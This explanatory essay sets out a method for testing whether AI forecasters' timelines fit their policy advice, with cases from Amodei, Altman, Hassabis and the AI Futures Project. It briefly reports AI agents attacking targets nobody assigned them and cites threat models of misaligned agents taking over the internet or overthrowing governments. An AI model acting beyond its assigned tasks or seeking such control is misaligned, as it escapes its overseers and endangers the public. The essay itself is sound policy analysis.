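# Checking Whether an Actor's AI Timelines Fit Its Policy Recommendations

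## What is being compared, and what counts as a mismatch

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that matches people across all mental work. The best timelines give a probability for each date, but many public ones give only a single year or the word "soon". Company heads, officials, professional forecasters and campaigners publish timelines, and many of them also tell governments or companies what to do about AI. Without knowing the future, anyone can check whether someone who believed the forecast could sensibly give that advice, and whether the person giving it acts as though they believe either one.

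In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that if present trends last "only a year or two longer", the likely result is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He compared the effect on policy to that of nuclear weapons, and added that he and others had strongly suspected for some time that this was a few years off. Yet by his own account, Anthropic had spent those years asking for laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures, limits on chip exports, and better data on how AI affects jobs. A government with a decade to prepare might well start with these measures, but they are an odd choice for one with only a few years, especially since, as he noted, Congress can take several years to act at all.

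Amodei answers that the measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". Whether that answer is adequate depends on exactly what needs explaining.

### Three comparisons that public argument runs together

Critics who say that an AI company "doesn't believe its own warnings" may be comparing any two of three things: its forecast, its recommendation, and its conduct. One small act by Anthropic shows how much the results of these comparisons can differ.

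In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic would start alone by keeping each new frontier model off research into better models for 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on a Reuters report, pointed out that the law Amodei wants would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. This compares a recommendation with conduct, and the difference is easy to defend. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, while a company that waits alone bears the whole disadvantage. Amodei had also described the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step.

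In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the same 14 days with the danger and found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. Amodei himself had given a timeline for that danger in September, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. This comparison is between forecast and conduct. The point about rivals helps less here, because it explains why one company would hold back only a little but not what 14 days could achieve.

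We can also compare the forecast with the recommendation by asking whether even 60 to 90 days between generations of models would be enough if the September forecast is right. Anthropic's behaviour has no bearing on this question, which would be the same whoever had made the proposal. None of the three comparisons tests whether the forecast is true, since a company's warning could still be true even if the company ignores it.

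### Why a forecast alone never implies a policy

The forecast "An AI researcher better than any human will arrive in 2027" describes the world. However precise its date, it doesn't by itself imply a recommendation about what people should do, such as "Governments should halt AI development." To get from a forecast to a recommendation, someone needs a bridging assumption, which is a value or a further belief that connects the two.

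The case for a pause shows how many of these an argument can contain. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published the group's new forecast and drew a call to pause from it. Set out in full, the argument needs something like this:

1. *Forecast.* An AI that a company would rather have than its entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027.
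2. *Danger.* Companies are not on course to make such an AI pursue the aims they intend, and a misaligned one set to building its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.
3. *Values.* Avoiding that outcome is worth some years without AI's further benefits.
4. *Others.* Rival companies will join a halt, and China will come into an agreement.

Therefore the industry should pause now, and governments should negotiate an international deal.

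The premises about the forecast and the danger are close to the group's own wording. The other two are reconstructions, but the conclusion does not follow without them or something similar. Changing any one of the four can reverse the policy recommendation.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast discussion, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI research will speed itself up explosively within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he thinks it is too early to pause. If dates like his are right, a pause now would use up political goodwill long before the danger it is meant to address. Both men still agreed that the world needs a workable plan and has none, so the later forecast weakens the case for pausing now but not the case for making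 a plan.

Amodei expects powerful AI about as soon as the AI Futures Project does, but he holds that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". If that view replaces the group's second premise, the advice becomes to keep building, carefully and somewhat more slowly. An actor can also expect AGI late and still see serious danger. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Its median expert expects AGI around 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the same institute, reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Someone who holds both views can want strict safety rules soon without expecting anything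 dramatic this decade. However, an event of that size is far less severe than losing control of AI altogether, so the figures support rules on misuse and testing better than they support a halt.

People who agree on every factual premise can still reach opposite conclusions because their values differ, and better forecasting won't settle that disagreement. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who gives enough weight to deaths like that may accept a risk of catastrophe that another person with the same estimates would refuse.

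The remaining premise is about what others would do. If China would continue regardless, an American halt would give it the lead, and Amodei gives this as a reason for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts the same conditional. He would pause at once and try very hard for a deal, but if negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. A change in this premise would therefore reverse his policy without changing his forecast.

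Lifland doesn't attribute his disagreement with Amodei to timelines either. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he puts the deal first. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be nearly enough, although Amodei's plan includes coordination with China. The two men have similar timelines but disagree on whether to pause, and anyone who inferred either man's timelines from his policy would get them wrong.

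### Coherence

An actor's forecast, recommendation and conduct are coherent if one plausible set of bridging assumptions can support all three. Calling them incoherent means claiming that no such set exists. This is a strong claim because a defender can refute it by producing one set, so the accuser has to rule out all of them, or at least all the serious candidates.

The assumptions must be plausible, because a strange enough assumption can connect any forecast to any policy, and then any actor could pass the test. An assumption can fairly be called plausible if an informed person could have held it on the evidence available at the time and it doesn't contradict other things the actor says. The actor must also rely on the same set of assumptions throughout. A company fails this requirement if it justifies mild advice by saying that nobody yet understands the risks, but defends a product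 launch in the same month by saying that it understands them well.

Amodei's early advice meets that standard. He offers two bridging assumptions. One is that policymakers who could see only the AI of the day would not have backed anything stronger. The other is that rules written before the risks had a clear shape would have missed them. He has some evidence for the second from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where, he says, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. He had made the political point before June, writing in January in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that calls for extreme action without the evidence to justify it had made a backlash inevitable.

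These assumptions imply that the advice should have become stricter as evidence arrived, which outsiders can check. It did become stricter. In June 2026 Amodei asked for compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block releases, in September for a slower pace of development, and in November for speed limits in law. The first assumption remains doubtful, because a leading company influences what seems politically possible, and stronger advice from Anthropic in 2024 might have changed that. If the assumption was false, the advice was mistaken but not incoherent.

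Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is a less settled case. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, reported on an interview he gave to the *Wall Street Journal* in October. He now expects AGI, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, in two to three years; earlier in the year he had said three to five. He also said that laws passed before anyone properly understands the technology will almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. Each view is reasonable, but holding both requires assuming either that the understanding will come within two or three years, with time left to legislate, or that something other than legislation will deal with the danger until it does. Hassabis says he thinks a great deal about solutions, which hints at the second assumption. He ought to explain how the two views fit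 together, but one interview is too little evidence to conclude that he can't.

### What a mismatch is not

People often bring a charge of incoherence when they mean something else.

An actor's policy recommendations can fit its timelines even if the timelines are wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had expected far too little. A superforecaster who had advised governments to wait because of such a forecast would have been mistaken, but the advice would have been entirely consistent with the forecast.

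Whether an actor is lying is a separate question from whether its timelines fit its policy recommendations. Suppose an executive privately expects AGI in 2045 but tells investors it will arrive in 2028 and asks Congress for emergency powers. The executive is lying about the timeline, but the public forecast and the policy request are consistent with each other.

When someone changes their mind, their earlier and later statements conflict only if a critic ignores the dates. In 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, Amodei thought slowing down AI development made little sense. He argued for slowing down in September 2026, after AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had given it.

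Hypocrisy means breaking a rule one urges on others, as when a campaigner tells everyone to cancel their chatbot subscriptions but keeps her own. It is one possible explanation for a gap between what an actor recommends and what it does, but only if the rule already applies to that actor. A company that says "we should all slow down if the others do" does not break its own rule by not slowing down alone.

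### Where timelines stand in late 2026

Several prominent forecasts moved sharply in November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher, the milestone in the argument for a pause, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar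 work will exist before 2028.

The group has also moved its forecasts later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

Others who take early dates seriously are slightly more cautious than the new forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Patel had argued for a year and a half that poor learning ability was holding models back, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*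 (2026) he says he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Sceptics' views vary widely. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic has sped up but argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, and that going from there to AI that surpasses experts in every field may require data that is slow to collect. He also doubts that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI sped up their work by as much as 12 times. Even a sevenfold speed-up, the figure he had used earlier to explain the acceleration, would mean that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers, asked a similar question about their teams, gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This second objection weakens the case for a runaway process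 more than it weakens METR's measurement of the overall pace.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives later dates still. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The survey set a high bar for AGI, requiring a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks of every desk occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. It also closed in May, six months before METR's report. The gap between "2027" and "2050" therefore overstates how far the two groups disagree.

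Given the uncertainty, Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail should little happen in 2027. Advice that works in both cases fits almost any of these forecasts, so the check is most useful on advice that works in only one.

### The order of the check

1. Fix what the actor said: the milestone, the date, the probability and any conditions, together with the recommendation made at about the same time.
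2. Write down the bridging assumptions that would join the two, beginning with the actor's own.
3. Find the threshold probability, the lowest chance of early arrival at which the measure is worth its cost, and see on which side of it the actor's forecast falls.
4. Ask whether the measure would take effect before the forecast date, and whether it is large enough for the danger the actor describes.
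5. Compare both forecast and recommendation with what the actor does, allowing for advice that depends on others acting too.
6. Look for one plausible set of assumptions that covers everything found so far. Only if the search fails, ask why: the actor may be deceiving others, or may have fallen into motivated reasoning, weighing evidence to reach a conclusion they want without meaning to deceive, or may hold an unusual view that nobody has yet asked them to explain.

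## Establishing what an actor has forecast and recommended

In 2025 Amodei predicted that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code. Many people took him to mean that companies would soon need 90% fewer programmers. He corrected them in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, by separating several milestones. In his account, AI first writes 90% of the code, then all of it. Later it does 90% of a software engineer's whole job, including testing features and setting up computer clusters, and later still all of that job as it exists today. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only after that, because they find new things to do in the meantime. He said the original prediction had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. A critic who had noted only "90% in six months" might have tested Amodei against a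 forecast he hadn't made, either by calling it false or by asking why he wasn't demanding emergency help for programmers.

A usable record describes the milestone by what the AI can do, and gives the probability, the predicted date, and the day from which the speaker was counting. It should also include the conditions, the audience, and whether the person was speaking for an organisation, since quotations tend to omit these.

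### Conditions, audience and organisation

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Amodei's figures in the February interview allow for disruption, such as a war over Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. Anyone comparing the two has to convert one into the other. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a one in four chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 70%, or about 53%. An investor would use the overall figure, but a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the 70%, because that is the chance of reaching the milestone if it does nothing. If the government then acts and the milestone doesn't arrive, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong.

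Organisations often publish a forecast date without the doubts of the person who proposed it. Patel reminded Amodei that Anthropic had predicted AI with the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei traced the date to his own essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, called it a hunch, and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. The record should list the company's forecast and its chief executive's separately. If no such AI exists by mid-2027, an observer will have a better complaint against Anthropic than against Amodei.

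The audience affects which part of a forecast a speaker puts first. Amodei told Patel that he wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* to get policymakers and other decision-makers to act faster. A writer with that aim has some reason to lead with the early end of the range, though this doesn't discredit his dates. The figures he gives when an interviewer presses him for a number are probably a better guide to what he believes.

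### Rebuilding a distribution from two numbers

Few speakers publish a full probability distribution, but two figures are often enough to sketch one. The simplest benchmark is a constant yearly rate: in every year that AI hasn't yet reached the milestone, it has the same chance *h* of doing so. The probability of arrival within *t* years is then

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

Suppose a speaker gives a 50% chance of arrival within two years and 90% within ten. The first figure implies that *h* is about 29% a year. If that rate continued, the chance of arrival within ten years would be 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, which is seven percentage points more than the speaker said. Because the speaker's two figures fix the share for years three to ten at 40%, those seven points must go after year ten or to "never".

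More than one curve fits a forecast of 50% within two years and 90% within ten. The yearly chance might fall to about 18% after the second year. Or there might be an 8% chance that the milestone never arrives, or arrives too late to matter for today's policy, with the yearly chance staying at about 33% in all other cases. The first curve gives 73% by year five and the second 79%, a difference that will seldom change anyone's advice. Ignoring the ten-year figure is a worse mistake than choosing the wrong curve. A critic who extrapolated from "50% in two years" alone would put the chance of a wait longer than ten years at 3%, when the speaker had put it at 10%, and might therefore call the speaker's preparations for that case incoherent.

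Amodei's February figures need some interpretation because he gave several. He called it a "50/50 thing" that a country of geniuses in a datacenter would arrive in one to two years, "maybe more like one to three". He put the chance of arrival within ten years at 90% early in the conversation and at "99%, 95%" later. The table compares each pairing of these figures with a constant yearly rate.

| 50% within | Constant rate gives, by year ten | If he means 90% by year ten | If he means 95% | If he means 99% |
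|---|---|---|---|---|
| two years | 97% | 7 points must move to late or never | 2 points must move | the yearly chance must rise |
| three years | 90% | the constant rate fits | the yearly chance must rise | the yearly chance must roughly double after year three |

The 90% figure has the most support, because Amodei said it was hard to go much higher and explained the remaining 10%. About half of that 10% is for the chance that war, or turmoil inside several companies at once, delays everything by ten years. The other half is for the chance that AI never fully masters tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He gave no similar explanation for the 99% figure, which he probably used for emphasis.

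He also expects AI to do all of software engineering within one or two years, and barring disasters, he has no doubt that it will within ten. So even in the half of his slow-timeline tail that comes from hard-to-check tasks, AI would take over programming. Advice about AI-driven hacking or automated AI research would remain relevant there, even if the country of geniuses never arrived.

His figures imply a 68% to 88% chance of arrival by February 2031, depending on how one reads them. A critic should test his recommendations against both ends of that range and allege an inconsistency only if it holds at both. The curve is less reliable for the first year. A constant rate would put 29 of the first 50 percentage points in that year, and someone who says "one to two years" presumably expects less than that.

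### How the meaning of AGI changes the result

Reconstructing an actor's probability distribution from its statements doesn't help if the statements refer to different milestones. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked about AGI for years, but he and the company have defined it in several ways. TIME reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat (2025) gave another of the company's definitions, AI systems "generally smarter than humans". In *Three Observations*, posted in February 2025, Altman (2025) called the term weakly defined and used it for a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. An AI could meet this last definition while still doing most jobs worse than people do. Altman added in a footnote that he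 wasn't reinterpreting the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, so the term also had a contractual meaning.

A careless choice among these definitions can create a mismatch. In *Reflections*, posted in January, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also held that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and let society adapt. This advice is unremarkable if AGI means the kind of agent he described a month later, a junior co-worker that needs a lot of supervision, but it looks insufficient if AGI means a system that outperforms people at most paid work. Because he wrote "as we have traditionally understood it", the stronger meaning is the fair one here. His position then also depends on society adapting about as fast as OpenAI releases new models. Someone could reasonably have believed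 in January 2025 that it would, so the stronger definition makes his position harder to defend but not incoherent.

A change of definition can also hide a mismatch. Altman guessed at a *New York Times* event in December 2024 that AGI would come sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less", as Heath reported for *The Verge*. He said that many of the safety concerns don't come with AGI, because there is a long way from there to superintelligence. An early date for AGI is then consistent with relaxed policy advice, since AGI is no longer the dangerous milestone. Checking the fit therefore requires the actor's forecast for the milestone it now considers dangerous, which in this case is superintelligence.

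Ten weeks earlier, Altman had written that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", in a blog post quoted by Morris (2024) in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*. Two thousand days would have meant early 2030 and three thousand late 2032, though "possible" commits him to no particular probability. In June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Moving the danger from AGI to superintelligence had therefore postponed it by a few years at most. In the 2025 post, he recommended solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He didn't say what should happen if superintelligence came before anyone had solved alignment, although his own dates made that the most important case to address.

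His later statements are harder to tie to a date. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). That is close to a proper forecast, since it gives a year and a rough degree of confidence, but the threshold is low enough that he may already think AI has passed it. In December 2026 he called it obvious that even current models can make new discoveries.

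Altman's remarks about the "singularity" can't be used as dates. In his June 2025 post, he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". In July 2026 he said "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*), and in December 2026 he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Taken literally, these remarks move the singularity from the past into the future. But he probably never used the word to mean a single event, since his 2025 post describes a gradual process, which has no definite start. The quotations are too loosely worded to show that his timeline has lengthened.

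### Why an honest forecast can differ from a belief

Even a forecast with a clear milestone and a number may not be the speaker's best estimate, even if the speaker isn't lying. Economists have studied two of the reasons why this happens.

One incentive that can distort a forecast is reputation. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who want the public to think them well informed. If the public took every forecast at face value, a forecaster whose private evidence pointed to an extreme answer would move towards the consensus, knowing that extreme evidence is often poor evidence and that others would suspect this. Once the public understands this, it stops taking forecasts at face value, and in the resulting equilibrium forecasts no longer lean towards the consensus but are imprecise. In a contest that rewards only the best forecast, contestants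 instead exaggerate whatever sets them apart, because someone who agrees with everybody else has to share the prize.

People who forecast AI face both kinds of reward. The reputational model could explain a vague phrase like "a few thousand days", and the contest model could explain a lone early date that would make the forecaster famous if it came true. Neither model is enough to establish that a given speaker is responding to these rewards, since the speaker may be vague because they are unsure, or give an unusual date because they disagree with other forecasters.

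The other reason is that errors in one direction can do more harm than errors in the other. Suppose a campaigner thinks that warning people a year too late is three times as bad as warning them a year too early, and that the harm grows in proportion to the error. The best single date to announce is then the one by which AI has a 25% chance of arriving. For the speaker with a 50% chance in two years, that date is about ten months away. The campaigner can sincerely say "prepare for this within ten months" while believing that the median is two years. This misleads listeners only if they take ten months to be the median.

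*Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann, 2005) turned this problem into a test. Economists had commonly assumed that overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, and had judged forecasters irrational when their errors leaned one way. The paper instead estimates which weighting of the two, if any, would make the observed errors the best a rational forecaster could have done. Allowing for unequal weights could significantly change the conclusion about whether International Monetary Fund and OECD forecasts of G7 budget deficits were rational.

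The method needs a series of forecasts with known outcomes. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can use its arrival to estimate which errors a speaker most wanted to avoid, though repeated short-range predictions like Amodei's about code might eventually make this possible. Until then, a critic can ask the speaker whether "2027" is a median, an early warning or the single most likely year. The same person may also have good reason to use one part of the probability distribution for public statements and another for spending decisions. Amodei wants policymakers to hear the warning in time, but says that buying data centres a year too early could bankrupt Anthropic.

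### What an actor asks for and what it would prefer

A recommendation can be as hard to establish as a forecast. Two articles about Altman's December podcast interview, for example, describe his proposal differently. Stanciuc reported that Altman wants AI labs to agree on limits to how fast AI can improve itself. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, wrote that Altman thinks governments will need to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The two versions differ on who would set the limit and on whether it would apply to the speed of improvement or the final level. In the sentence that both articles quote, Altman said that "we" will need limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go, but didn't say who should set them. Until he does, nobody can tell whether his proposal is strong enough for his forecast.

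The record should also show what kind of recommendation the actor is making. It may be the actor's ideal policy, the most the actor thinks a legislature would pass, or a conditional recommendation, such as an offer to slow down if rivals do. A forecast that justifies the ideal policy can look badly out of line with the one the actor thinks could pass, so confusing the two leads to false charges of inconsistency and can also hide real inconsistencies.

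In their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Gabe criticised their own side. By their account, many people in AI safety privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI, and that continuing carried a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. In public, many of the same people praised responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to stop if its safeguards fall short. They reasoned that a halt was infeasible and that asking for one would damage their credibility when they argued for measures they could get. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because it predictably misleads others about what the speakers believe. They also thought it self-defeating, since a halt seems extreme partly because the people who favour it won't say so. Leahy and Gabe had themselves been told many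 times that their view was a minority one.

One commenter replied that the essay had the beliefs wrong, and offered figures while warning that they were not well considered. The commenter put the overall chance of catastrophe at 35%. It would be 25% if the US government had ordered a pause in 2024 on training ever larger models, 5% with a good regulator enforcing something like responsible scaling policies, and 3% with an international halt of ten years or more that also covered chip production. Someone with these beliefs can campaign for the regulator in good faith, because a full halt would lower the risk by only two more percentage points. The simple pause reduces the risk least because chips and algorithms would keep improving while it lasted. "Pause" therefore needs defining as carefully as "AGI" does, since two people who say they oppose a pause may be rejecting different policies.

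The figures support the regulator less than they appear to. As the commenter acknowledged, they include what each policy's adoption would reveal about the world. A world that passes good regulation is probably careful in other ways, and that care would account for part of the fall from 35% to 5%. A recommendation should rest only on the policy's own effect, which is smaller. Another commenter doubted that such policies would ever make a company stop. Without objective tests that everyone has accepted, a company can always argue that it would achieve nothing by being the only one to stop. Anyone persuaded by this has to raise the 5% estimate, perhaps by a lot. The charge then holds against people who have privately raised their estimate but still praise the policies in public, not against those who still believe the low figure. Neither side said how many people are in each group.

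A third commenter, who had spoken to a number of people in AI policy while evaluating grants, said that many of them argued for regulation by pointing to AI-designed bioweapons, which they did fear, although they were more worried about AI taking over. The commenter wouldn't call this a lie unless they played down the greater fear when asked directly. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the original essay, counts as lying anything that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs, even by accident. Whichever definition is right, the omission can mislead a critic who knows only the stated reason. A licensing system may seem excessive as a defence against bioweapons but be modest as a defence against a takeover, so the critic could accuse its supporters of overreacting when their greater fear would justify more.

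The remedy is to ask the actor publicly what it would do if the decision were its own, what it is asking for now, and why the two differ. One of the commenters thought it would be useful for people and organisations in the debate over a halt to state both their ideal and their current request, but said this might not be useful in many other cases.

Amodei came close to doing so in the February interview, when Patel asked why Anthropic had opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. He agreed that some state laws were bad, and called a Tennessee bill against training AI to give emotional support "dumb". He wanted a single federal standard that states could not depart from. He opposed the ban because it came with no federal plan, and because on his timeline "10 years is an eternity". Someone who knew only that Anthropic opposed the ban would think he favoured fifty different sets of rules,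 but he ranked them second, behind a federal standard and ahead of a decade with no rules. He also said the law should go beyond transparency once there was strong evidence of a particular danger, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, which he thought might come later in 2026. Outsiders can therefore check his later, stricter advice against that condition and rough date.

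## The probability a recommendation depends on

Amodei's condition for going beyond transparency laws is a threshold, but he doesn't give a number for it. Most burdensome proposals about AI also have a threshold, because they are worth adopting only if the probability that AI will arrive soon is high enough. Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and they have a formula for calculating the threshold.

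Suppose a measure brings a net gain of *B* if AI reaches the milestone early and a net loss of *C* if it arrives late. With a probability *p* of early arrival, the measure is worth adopting when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the medical version in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold in the equivalent form 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the harm of treating someone who is healthy. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of running a test first, which matters below.

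If *B* is four times *C*, the threshold is 20%. An actor who gives early arrival a 50% chance is above the threshold and can recommend the measure. An actor who gives it a 5% chance can recommend the measure only if it believes *B* is at least 19 times *C*. In general, an actor who gives early arrival a probability of *p* is exactly on the threshold when *B*/*C* equals (1 − *p*)/*p*. A supporter of the measure has to believe the ratio is at least that high, and an opponent has to believe it is no higher.

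| Actor's probability of early arrival | *B*/*C* at which the actor is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |

"Early" has to mean early for the measure in question: so soon that anyone who waited for clearer signs would adopt it too late. (If even immediate adoption would be too late, *B* is zero or negative and no forecast can justify the measure.)

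*B* is also much smaller than the harm from the catastrophe the measure is meant to prevent. Suppose the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the measure's cost, early AI has a 10% chance of causing it, and the measure removes one twentieth of that risk. The expected benefit is then five times the cost, so *B* = 4*C* after subtracting the cost, and the threshold is 20%. If the measure removed half the risk, the threshold would be 2%. Two people who agree on when AI will arrive and how dangerous it would be can therefore have very different thresholds if one of them thinks the measure would hardly work.

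Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors can count an outcome twice when they define a disease by the outcome the treatment prevents. A critic can make the same mistake with AI forecasts. If an actor's 5% is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, rather than of AGI by 2030, it already includes the chance that AGI turns out badly, so the critic shouldn't multiply it by that chance.

### Running the test over a range

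Nobody knows *B*/*C* for an AI policy precisely, so a critic should choose a range that informed people could defend, and choose it before looking up the actor's forecast. If the range for a measure is 2 to 30, the threshold is somewhere between about 3% and 33%. An actor whose probability falls between those figures can coherently support or oppose the measure. Supporting it is incoherent only if the actor's probability is below 3%, and opposing it only if the probability is above 33%.

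Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about a pause. Kokotajlo gave a probability of more than 50% to an explosive speed-up of AI research within three years, and Erdil gave 10–20%. If the measure addresses that danger, Kokotajlo couldn't coherently oppose it, while Erdil could support or oppose it. For a measure as disputed as a pause, the range of defensible thresholds is far wider, and the test probably won't show that either of them is inconsistent. The test is more useful when an actor takes positions on several measures. A company that gives early AI a 50% probability and opposes compulsory testing must think that testing would do less good if AI comes early than harm if it comes late. It can't then support a rule that would do as much harm in the late case and less good in the early one.

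Even people who accept the formula don't follow it exactly. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, considered hypothetical cases of a lung clot and of leukaemia. More of them chose to treat when the benefit was larger relative to the harm, as the threshold model predicts. But a model that combined calculation with anticipated regret matched their choices better than calculation alone, even though the researchers had told them the calculated threshold. The sample was small and involved no real patients. Still, a policymaker who ends up a few percentage points on the wrong side of a threshold may also be weighing anticipated regret, so a critic should look for larger gaps.

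### Clark's two lists

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, asked himself this question in *Import AI 405*, a March 2025 issue of his newsletter. He wrote that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and that he was increasingly worried that people who expected it in late 2026 or 2027 might be right. Yet everything he had advocated would be just as useful if AI came in 2035 or 2040. He called these "no regret" actions and asked whether they would be enough on the shorter timeline. His answer was "almost certainly not!" He then listed measures with bigger drawbacks, which he might regret if AI came late.

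| Measure | Cost if AI comes late, by Clark's account | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party measurement and evaluation of AI | None to regret | About zero |
| Government monitoring of AI's effect on the economy | None to regret | About zero |
| Investment in chip factories and electricity | None to regret | About zero, unless faster AI is itself a danger |
| More investment in the security of AI developers | None to regret | About zero |
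| Extreme security inside AI companies | Slower progress, miserable staff, and perhaps a later retreat from security | Well above zero |
| Compulsory third-party testing before release | Friction and political backlash | Well above zero |
| Publicising or demonstrating specific misuses | A public that stops listening, and possible copycats | Probably the highest |

The first four measures pass at any probability because *C* is zero or negative. For the same reason, supporting them reveals almost nothing about an actor's timeline. If people who expect AGI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2045 are equally likely to want better data on the economy, then knowing that someone wants it doesn't help to tell which date they expect. Such support therefore doesn't show that an actor secretly expects AI late or that it takes short timelines seriously.

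The chip factories and power plants are the weakest entry on the no-regret list. They could make AI arrive sooner, which is a drawback to anyone who thinks the world isn't ready for it. Clark's label is therefore right only if building capacity does more good than harm.

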